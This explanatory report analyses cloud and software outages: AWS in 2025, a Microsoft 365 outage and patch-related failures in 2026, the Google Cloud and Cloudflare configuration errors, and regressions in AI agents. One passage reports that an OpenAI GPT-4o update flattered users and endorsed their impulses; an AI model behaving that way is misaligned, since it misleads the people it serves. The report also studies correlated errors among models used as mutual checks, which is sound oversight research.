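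Some AWS services that had recovered with DynamoDB now failed again. Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, had mostly been working since 2:24 AM. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks caused Lambda's automation to shut down some of its servers, and it could not easily replace them because of the trouble with EC2. Engineers held back background jobs so that Lambda could first respond to people and programs that were waiting. Amazon Connect, which runs call centers, also began to fail again at 7:04 AM. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some call center workers could not sign in.

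### Redshift and the Support Center

Redshift, AWS's service for analyzing large amounts of data, had two problems of its own. One affected customers in every AWS region, who could not run queries until 1:20 AM if they signed in through IAM, the service that manages users and permissions. Redshift called IAM in Northern Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to, even if the customer kept all its data and servers in Europe. AWS calls this a defect. Customers whose user accounts were stored in Redshift itself were not affected.

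The second problem affected only Northern Virginia but lasted much longer. Redshift runs each customer's queries on a group of servers called a cluster, and these servers must regularly refresh their credentials. When credentials expired during the outage, Redshift's automation tried to replace the servers. EC2 could not launch new ones, so the replacements stalled and left the clusters unable to answer queries. At 6:45 AM engineers stopped the backlog of unfinished replacements from growing, and at 2:46 PM new servers began to arrive. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began. AWS does not say how well the clusters would have worked if the automation had not tried to replace their servers.

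The Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region as planned but still turned people away until 2:40 AM. It relied on another system for account information. AWS had designed it to bypass that system if requests failed, for example with a timeout or an error code, but this time the requests appeared to succeed and returned wrong information, which led the Support Center to block legitimate customers. The Support Center would have needed a way to check whether the information made sense to catch the error.

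### Claims that go beyond AWS's account

Outsiders can measure when AWS's services stopped responding, but they have to infer why, and some inferred more than the evidence supported.

According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, millions of servers and programs retried at once when DynamoDB came back, and this retry storm overwhelmed its control plane and made DNS fail a second time. AWS's timeline shows no second DNS failure, and Howard said that Route 53 behaved normally throughout. AWS attributes the congestive collapse to the lease manager's own repeated attempts. Retries by customers may have slowed the recovery, but AWS has published nothing that shows it.

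*What caused the large AWS outage?*, which Gergely Orosz wrote in the days after the outage, says the Planner had started producing plans much faster. AWS says only that the Planner kept running and produced many newer plans. Howard said that no one would ever have discovered the race if the Planner had made fewer plans. Most of the plans dealt with routine changes that could have waited. The number of plans therefore mattered, but there is no evidence that it rose that night.

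Demirbas suggests that AWS had split the Enactor's work into separate steps to make it faster, but Howard's talk suggests the reason was to keep the system simple. He said his team does not much care about throughput and has three Enactors only to make sure that one is always working. The team had considered locking all the endpoints together but decided against it because it would have made the system more complicated.

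The unrelated network fault misled outsiders too. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes lost data at the edge of AWS's network from 11:49 PM and treats it as the first visible symptom of the DynamoDB failure. The time and place match the separate fault McCullagh described, so ThousandEyes probably measured the loss correctly but misidentified its cause.

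AWS's messages during the outage were also confusing. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the company first pointed to DNS, then to EC2's internal network, and later to the system that monitors the health of load balancers. These explanations roughly match the successive stages of the failure, though they looked like changes of mind.

The Register, another technology site, blamed the length of the outage on experienced engineers leaving Amazon. McCullagh's account of the DynamoDB repair is evidence against this for that team. The seven DynamoDB engineers who joined the call had worked at Amazon for more than 50 years between them, and some had built the Enactor. But most of the delay came later, in EC2, and his account of the repair does not cover how experienced the EC2 engineers were.

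### What AWS changed

AWS announced four specific changes in its summary, and each addresses a different stage of the outage.

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Fix the race and add protections against incorrect DNS plans before turning the Planner and Enactors back on | An out-of-date check let an old plan replace a new one, and the clean-up deleted the plan in use |
| Add tests of how the lease manager recovers | The lease manager went into congestive collapse |
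| Limit incoming work in EC2's data propagation systems according to the length of the queue | Network Manager fell behind on its backlog |
| Limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover between zones | False health check results took healthy servers out of service |

Howard said AWS had fixed the race condition by October 22 and restarted the automation in every region by October 28. The new tests for the lease manager are a weaker remedy, since they can reveal a risk of collapse but do not remove it. AWS says it took further steps on the night of the outage to prevent the Support Center problem from recurring. It lists no specific fix for either of Redshift's problems, but promises to keep looking for ways to avoid similar failures.

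AWS has not said how much capacity a load balancer will still be able to remove. A limit protects against mistaken health checks but can worsen the response to a large, real failure. Suppose an application has 30 servers, ten in each of three zones, and needs 18 to carry its load. If false health checks remove two zones, the remaining ten servers are overloaded. With a limit of ten removals, 20 servers stay in service, which is enough. But if the two zones have really failed, the same limit leaves ten failed servers in service, and half of the traffic goes to them.

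Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, argues in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) that this limit is itself more automation. Automation of this kind, he says, prevents common failures but makes a system harder to understand, and so creates rarer failures that can be much worse. He still does not think the limit is a bad idea. In a later post (Surfing Complexity, 2025), he lists five safeguards that each had a good reason to exist but combined to cause the DNS fault: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the pointer for going back to an earlier plan. He therefore wants companies to prepare for unforeseen failures with spare capacity, manual controls and people who know when to use them. The switch that turned off automatic failover was one such control.

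One outage cannot show whether these safeguards do more harm than good, because the failures they prevent do not appear in incident reports. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who calculated shortly after the outage that availability had been 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. The one-year figure equals about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this outage.

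AWS also wants to prevent a single DNS update from taking down DynamoDB for a whole region again. It is dividing the database into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers. Parts of DynamoDB already worked this way in October 2025, but DNS management did not. Howard said each cell will get its own DNS name and its own system for managing it. The change will take time because customers have to update the software they use to connect.

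His team has also considered sending routine DNS changes through a slow, careful process and keeping a fast one for emergencies. That would leave fewer plans that could race with each other. But the fast process would then run so rarely that the team might find out during the next outage that it no longer worked.

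## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 and the rush to patch flaws found by AI

At 16:20 UTC on November 12, 2026, Microsoft 365 customers around the world began to lose access to their email. The fault was in the servers through which users reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service. It also disrupted the messaging app Teams, file storage, and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). News reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) describe businesses, hospitals, police departments and schools trying to work around it.

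Over the next five days, the US government briefly stopped flights nationwide, large banks had payment delays, and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) slowed down. A senator's office blamed the bank and NSA failures on botched patches and said AI had found the flaws the patches were meant to fix. Microsoft named a different cause for its outage.

### The defect and the conditions that exposed it

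Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on November 20, traces the outage to a defect in Windows that had been present for some time without causing trouble. The defect was only in the configuration of Windows that Exchange Online used, not in the standard version. Under heavy load, it made the gateway servers that pass customers' requests to Exchange Online stop responding.

The servers stalled because of lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a table in memory, while other tasks wait. If tasks arrive faster than the lock can pass from one to the next, requests pile up even though the processors have time to spare. Spiker reports that the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. A machine with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock.

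Microsoft introduced the defect in a July update. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, says the update was a fix for an earlier issue, which may or may not have been a security flaw. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because Microsoft ran them on older, less powerful machines with a different mix of traffic.

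About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic switched automatically from one of Microsoft's two gateway systems to the other, which also served Exchange Online. Such switches normally keep a service running when something goes wrong. This one increased the load on the second system and changed its mix of traffic, and a few servers in some regions began to fail.

Nearly 14% of that system's capacity was also out of service. Losing 14% of the servers increases the load on each remaining server by about 16% if the total load stays the same. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The third condition was the daily peak in North American traffic.

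Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would not have disrupted service without the defect. Outsiders cannot check this, and an earlier outage gives some reason to doubt it. In January 2026, six months before the faulty update, Microsoft 365 was down for hours. National CIO Review's *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* reports that Microsoft blamed high load and reduced capacity during maintenance, along with another company's network fault. That outage may have involved different servers, but it shows that maintenance during heavy use could cause problems before the defect existed.

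### How redistribution spread the failure

When a load balancer moves a failed server's traffic to the others, they need enough spare capacity to handle it. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80, for a total of 800. If two fail and customers keep sending requests at the same rate, the other eight receive 100 each, which is all they can handle. If a third fails, the remaining seven are overloaded, with 114 each. Another soon fails, leaving six with 133 each, and then another, leaving five with 160. If this continued, the last server would receive all 800.

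| Servers still working | Requests per server each second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80% |
| 8 | 100 | 100% |
| 7 | 114 | 114% |
| 5 | 160 | 160% |
| 2 | 400 | 400% |

A group of N servers running at a fraction u of capacity can lose at most N × (1 − u) of them before the rest are overloaded. Ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, running at 80% of capacity, can therefore lose two. A hidden defect shrinks this margin. If it makes servers freeze at 85 requests a second, losing one server raises the load on the other nine to about 89 each, and they all freeze. Until then, the operators see servers at 80% of their supposed capacity and believe they can lose two.

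Microsoft's gateways failed in a similar way. The load balancing system moved traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which made the defect more likely to appear there too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If demand had stayed the same and been spread evenly, each remaining server would have had to carry about five times its usual load.

An overload of this kind is easy to confuse with a retry storm, because traffic to each working server rises steeply in both cases. Microsoft's engineers took about three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to work out that total traffic had not grown and that the remaining servers were overloaded because others were missing. Retries may have added to the load, but Microsoft's explanation does not depend on them.

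Refusing some traffic could have stopped the cascade in the ten-server example. When the third server failed, the load balancer could have turned away 100 of the 800 requests each second. One request in eight would have failed, but the seven remaining servers would have kept running. With the hidden defect, the same policy would have worked only if the traffic limit was set low enough, and operators who don't know about a defect have no reason to lower it.

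The failure also spread across regions. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into "capacity units", and the boundaries between them should have contained the damage. According to the preliminary report, "a separate issue" prevented this. That issue may have mattered as much as the defect itself, since working boundaries could have kept the outage regional.

### Why restarting the servers did not work

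By 22:00 UTC, engineers had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the components causing trouble, and changed the settings on some machines. None of this had worked. Over the next few hours they shifted traffic and returned servers to service, but the servers stopped responding again once traffic reached them.

In the ten-server example, if all ten have failed and engineers restart two, the load balancer sends 400 requests a second to each, and both fail again at once. If servers freeze above 85 requests a second, two can safely handle 170, about a fifth of the demand, so the engineers have to hold back the rest until more servers are ready. In a status message that Tsai quotes, Microsoft described a more careful approach of isolating part of the infrastructure, restarting the affected components there, and bringing traffic back to see whether they stay up before doing the same elsewhere.

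Redmond's email started arriving again at about 10:00 UTC on November 13, nearly 18 hours after the outage began, but 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, gives 16:10 UTC as the end of the disruption. Microsoft then worked through a backlog of email and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on November 14. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that no email had been lost but advised readers to check that important messages had arrived.

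The outage also disrupted some of the tools companies use to deal with emergencies. Administrators could not reach parts of Intune, which manages employees' devices, and Microsoft's security product Defender was also affected. Ticong (2026) raised the concern in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that critical security alerts might not have reached the people who needed them.

This was probably a metastable failure. It lasted through the night in North America, long after the traffic peak that helped start it, and servers that came back failed again under redistributed load. This is uncertain because the missing capacity and the extra Teams traffic were also part of the trigger, and they may have remained for much of the outage.

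The final report lists next steps extending into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet. Removing the defect would restore the servers' expected capacity, but it would not change what happens to traffic when servers fail. A different defect could set off the same cascade unless the boundaries between capacity units stop it from spreading or the gateways reject requests they cannot handle.

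### The other outages of that week

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages between November 12 and 17, including Microsoft's. News reports attributed none of them to a cyberattack. The stated causes of the other eight have little in common.

| Date | Organization | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nationwide halt to departures | A new router, as a working hypothesis |
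| Nov. 13 | Workday, a maker of payroll software | Payroll and timekeeping disrupted | Services at a backup site wrote to the live databases |
| Nov. 13 | Anthropic | Errors on its chat site, API and coding agent | None found |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | Departures delayed during a 1.5-hour outage | None found |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments delayed | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
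| Nov. 17 | NSA | Slow internal network | A patch for flaws in PHP |
| Nov. 17 | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay disrupted | An internal update |
| Nov. 17 | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | None found |

The FAA's failure most resembles the overloads described so far. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says that a technical problem began at about 3:30 PM Eastern time on November 13 and that the agency stopped flights as a precaution. Hochstein, summarizing the agency's account, writes that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had saturated the FAA's telecommunications network. The agency suspected a router it had just installed in El Dorado, Arkansas. *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) reports that the router was misconfigured and flooded slower, older equipment across the country with data.

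The repeated connection attempts look like retries, though this is only an inference from their number and timing. The FAA responded by halting the installation of new routers, according to Richardson (2026) in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Richardson also says the failure led to the cancellation of nearly 20,000 flights. That figure needs confirmation because it is very large for a stop that began in mid-afternoon.

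At United, the outage affected software that pilots use to communicate and to get the final weight of an aircraft before takeoff. Hochstein found no explanation of what had failed. Workday's outage began at its backup site, which exists so that the company can keep working after a disaster. Services there changed the live data and left it inconsistent.

Without a count of similar incidents in ordinary weeks, nine outages in six days are weak evidence of a shared cause. Large companies have outages all the time, and reporters had more reason to cover a sign-in problem at a hotel chain after Microsoft's outage.

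### What is known about the NSA and the banks

Public reports explicitly link only one of the nine outages, the NSA's, to patching security flaws. In October, the agency had urged organizations to install critical patches for PHP, a programming language many websites use. KIRO 7's *NSA warns bugs in coding language expose government websites to potential attacks* (2026) reported on October 22 that the foundation behind PHP had told users to update their code or take their sites offline.

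On November 17, NSANet, the network NSA employees use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who traced the outage to the PHP patches.

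*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said that NSA leaders staggered employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the system. The article quotes no official on this. Staggering arrivals was a form of load shedding that limited the number of people using the network instead of the number of requests. The disruption lasted three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency was mostly back to normal by November 20. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported that day that the network appeared to be working again.

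It is unclear whether a rush to fix flaws found by AI brought down the network. As of November 18, according to Matishak, it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw. NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not sound like an emergency, although agencies have reasons to play down their failures. The outage came almost four weeks after the public warnings.

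The evidence about the banks is weaker. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked both the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches. Warner is the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his office may have had information the public did not. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

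JPMorgan attributed the problem to a software bug and did not mention a patch. Both accounts could be true, because a patch can introduce a bug. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, but the three outages may not have been independent. The fault at JPMorgan delayed payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between US bank accounts, and triggered delays at other major banks, according to an Associated Press headline cited by Hochstein. One failure at JPMorgan could therefore account for much of what customers saw elsewhere.

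Administration officials said that the NSA's trouble had no connection to the failures in airlines, banks and Microsoft's products. That could be true even if Warner's office is right about the patches, because organizations under the same pressure to patch quickly could have similar failures in the same week without sharing any equipment or software. The failures would be correlated because of how people work, which makes the common cause harder to find in any one company's logs.

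### Are people testing patches too slowly?

Banks did have more patches to install. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own employees in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. The disclosure shows how much work AI's discoveries had created, but it does not link any particular patch to an outage.

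Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while testing and deployment remain "at human speed". Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the recent outages to "a deluge of patches". Amit Shah, founder of the AI company InstaLILY, blamed how organizations use AI tools. He said an AI may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else a fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. All three run technology companies that may benefit if customers see a need for new tools.

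Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that staff cannot always test every update fully, but he does not call this a failure of implementation. He expects the number of flaws discovered to rise, peak and then fall as organizations repair the underlying problems in their software. He compares the work to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

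The disagreement is partly about how long the surge will last, but even a temporary surge can leave a long backlog. Suppose a team can properly test 50 patches a week and AI's discoveries raise the number of new patches to 80 a week. After ten weeks, 300 patches are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks to be tested. If the flow then drops to 40 a week, catching up takes another 30 weeks. The team could halve the time it spends on each test and handle 100 a week, but more faulty patches would get through. If it keeps testing properly, attackers have six weeks to exploit each flaw. Testing the most urgent patches first can reduce both risks, but only if the team can tell which ones they are.

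Steinhauer's prediction depends on organizations fixing flaws faster than new ones appear. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, which supports his prediction. But programmers keep writing new code, patches can introduce flaws, and a stronger model may find flaws that an earlier one missed, so the discoveries could come in several waves. Faulty patches caused outages long before AI began finding security flaws, so better evidence would be the share of patches that cause outages, measured before and after the surge in AI's discoveries.

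Slower patching would not have prevented Microsoft's outage. The company spread the July update over several weeks, and the defect caused no trouble for more than three months after that. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they did not run the newer machines under realistic peak loads, with some of the servers missing and the Teams traffic added.

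## Faulty configuration copied everywhere at once: Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

Microsoft released its faulty July update over several weeks, as companies usually do with new software. Google and Cloudflare also release software in stages, but in 2025 both sent some of the data their software reads, such as usage limits and lists, to every location almost at once. So a bad database entry at Google and a bad file at Cloudflare crashed servers around the world.

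### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

When a program sends a request to a Google Cloud API, software called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the amount of a service the customer may use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied each policy change to all these databases within seconds.

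Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The rollout caused no failures because the faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during that time.

At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, such a change arrived with some fields left blank by mistake, and every region had a copy within seconds. When the new code tried to read the missing data, it hit a null pointer, a reference that points to nothing. The code did not handle this error, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

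Google (2025) lists more than 70 cloud products that had trouble, along with Gmail and nine other Workspace products. Virtual servers already running kept running. The list includes the API through which cloud customers call Google's Gemini models, so agents that relied on it may have stopped.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" to turn off the new checks, and it was in place everywhere 40 minutes after the failure began. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database they all had to read. The copies lacked the randomized backoff that would have spread out their attempts. The engineers limited how many copies could start at once and sent some traffic to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

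Google says it would have caught the fault if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, since the fault did not appear until two weeks after the rollout. A flag would have limited the damage if the blank policy had arrived while the checks were on in only a few places. If Google had already turned them on everywhere, the flag would only have given engineers another way to turn the checks off, as the red button did.

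### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request it considers. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new feature file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

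Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that builds the feature file queries the database for the columns of a certain table. The database holds a main version of that table and underlying copies where the data is stored. Before the change, the query returned only the columns of the main version. Because the query did not specify a version, after the change it also returned the columns of the underlying copies, and the program received many features more than once.

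The file normally lists about 60 features. The software that reads it reserves memory for 200 features in advance, which makes it run faster. The new file had more than 200, although Cloudflare also says the file had doubled in size, which would make only about 120. The software detected that the file was too long but had no way to handle the error, so it crashed. Visitors then saw error pages instead of websites.

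Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of this software to a newer one, and the newer version crashed. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors.

The fault came and went because engineers were making the permission change gradually across a group of database machines. Every five minutes, the query produced a new file for the network, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a machine that already had the change. The whole network would fail, recover and fail again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although another company hosts it. This coincidence led some engineers to suspect an attack on both, because they had recently seen large attacks that flood servers with traffic.

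The report gives two times for the start, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline. For the first hour and a half, engineers concentrated on a storage service called Workers KV, where the trouble first appeared. At 13:05 they let it bypass the failing software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident the feature file was the trigger, and by 14:30 a good copy had reached the whole network. Customers then rushed to sign in to Cloudflare's control panel and overloaded it until about 15:30. Everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

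### Why extra copies did not help

Cloud companies run the same program in many places because fires, power cuts and broken machines usually strike one place at a time. If each of three regions independently has a 1% chance of being down for such a reason, the chance that all three are down is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that all three have just received data that crashes them, the chance of losing every region rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth region would make the first kind of total failure a hundred times rarer, but it would not make the second any rarer, because it would receive the same data.

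Both companies rolled out one change gradually, then lost the benefit of that precaution at the next step. Google released its code region by region, but sent the policy that triggered the fault to every region at once. Cloudflare changed its database machines gradually, but any file that a changed machine produced went to the entire network.

### Staged rollout and validation

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a small part of its system and watches for errors before continuing. Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its own employees' traffic, moving on to growing shares of customers, and automatically reversing a release that caused trouble. In its plan to prevent similar outages, Cloudflare (2025) promised to roll out configuration changes the same way.

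Suppose a company sends each change to 1% of its servers, then 10%, then 50%, then all of them, and waits half an hour between steps. A file that crashes servers immediately would take down only 1% of them, but every harmless change would take 90 minutes to reach all the servers. This delay matters most for security fixes. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare had a second outage while rushing out protection against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) says the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. A slower release might have prevented it, but would have given attackers more time to use the flaw.

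Google has also promised to roll out its policy data gradually. During a rollout, different regions will have different policies, and Hochstein wonders whether this inconsistency will cause an outage in a few years.

Programmers routinely check what customers type in before using it, but they often trust files that their own company's programs have made. A check for duplicates, or for more than 200 features, would have stopped Cloudflare's bad file before it went out. The software that reads the file also needs a safe response to bad data. It can keep using the last good file, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", or let traffic through without the check that depends on the file, which engineers call "fail open". Google plans to make Service Control fail open. That makes sense for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm, but a permission check that fails open could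 let in an intruder.

Validation catches only the mistakes that engineers have thought of. A file with 60 plausible but useless features would pass. A staged rollout can catch unforeseen mistakes, as long as their effects appear during the rollout and somebody is measuring them.

By May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) had finished building Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages and reverses it automatically. The company says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. The safety work also caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Cloudflare (2026) reports that engineers had tried to automate a risky manual task, removing internet addresses that customers had brought to its network, and that the new automation failed.

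### Changes that reach every agent

Agents from one provider often share a model, a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and definitions of the tools they can call. The provider can change any of these for all its users within days.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made its coding agent, Claude Cowork and its kit for building agents worse. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the coding agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On March 26, it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the code clear reasoning again at every later step, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25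 words. By April 20, it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, much as Cloudflare's alternating files looked like an attack. The March 26 bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The April 16 instruction had been tested for weeks, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop in performance. The models themselves had not changed, and developers who called them directly through the API were not affected.

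The damage was visible in the agents' behavior. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she found are consistent with it. Unlike a crashed server, which returns errors that a monitoring program can count, a weakened agent still returns well-formed answers and tool calls, so it would pass a simple health check.

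A company can also approve a bad model after a staged rollout if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The update reached everyone within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours.

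Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts with waiting periods for changes that might make its agent less capable, and OpenAI has added tests for flattery.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A business could protect itself from one provider's bad update by using models from several. It might also have the models check each other's work, but this helps only if they make different mistakes.

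*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, averaged across pairs. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and about 13%.

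Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers had some models grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Models can agree more often than chance would predict without sharing a defect. Some wrong answers are tempting, and people choose them too. If a question's official answer is wrong, two models that give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. But a second model that gives the same tempting wrong answer as the first is still a poor check on it.

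Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

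*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three agents with different models to decide how real events had turned out. The correlation between two agents' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The agents often failed together because they had retrieved ambiguous or misleading evidence, which a different model would not fix. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, for three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

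Mixing models still helps somewhat. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether models could read a teammate from a transcript. Four different Claude models all misread the teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the more accurate Opus model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger gain in programming, where a vote among three versions of a program written by agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

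### Three agents that check one another

Suppose the online shop has three agents judge whether each proposed change to its database is safe, and each agent misjudges about 10% of the changes. If their errors are independent, all three misjudge about 1 change in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and exactly two misjudge about 27 in 1,000. A majority vote therefore makes about 28 mistakes per 1,000 changes, compared with about 100 for a single agent.

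Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.6, within the range measured for the three agents that judged real events. In a simple model of this, the agents are either all right or all wrong on each of 600 of the 1,000 changes, and they err independently on the other 400. They are then all wrong on about 60 of the first group and almost none of the second. The majority vote makes about 71 mistakes.

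| Errors per 1,000 changes | All three wrong | Agents disagree | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 270 | 28 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 60 | 108 | 71 |
| Identical | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The shop could ask a person to decide whenever the agents disagree. If that person is always right, the only mistakes left are the changes that all three agents misjudge. With independent errors, the person reviews 270 changes and one mistake remains. With correlated errors, the person reviews only 108 changes, but 60 mistakes remain. The manager sees fewer disagreements and might conclude that the agents have become more reliable.

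Replacing one agent with another company's model would probably lower the correlation, but the studies suggest it would stay well above zero. A check that doesn't use a model may help more. An ordinary program could count the records a change would delete and block the change if the count exceeds a limit, much as a check on the number of features would have stopped Cloudflare's file. This program wouldn't make the agents' mistakes, but it would still approve a change that deleted the wrong records if their number was within the limit.

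## Hidden dependencies that block repair: OpenAI in 2024 and Facebook in 2021

During Google's June 2025 outage, engineers could still reach a switch that turned off the faulty code. In December 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's engineers found the cause of an outage within minutes but could not reach the system they needed to remove it. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost so much of their network that they had to travel to the data centers. At both OpenAI and Facebook, the repair had a hidden dependency. It relied on another system that was part of the failure, and nobody had known of or planned for that reliance.

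### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters. Each cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, managed by a program called Kubernetes. Kubernetes' control plane starts and configures programs through its API servers, while the data plane runs the models that answer users. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company deployed a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to monitor its control planes more closely. The service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources in larger clusters.

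Together, these two effects make the load grow roughly with the square of the number of nodes. If each node's request requires one unit of work per node in the cluster, 100 nodes create 10,000 units and 3,000 nodes create nine million. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. It had checked how much memory and processor time the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

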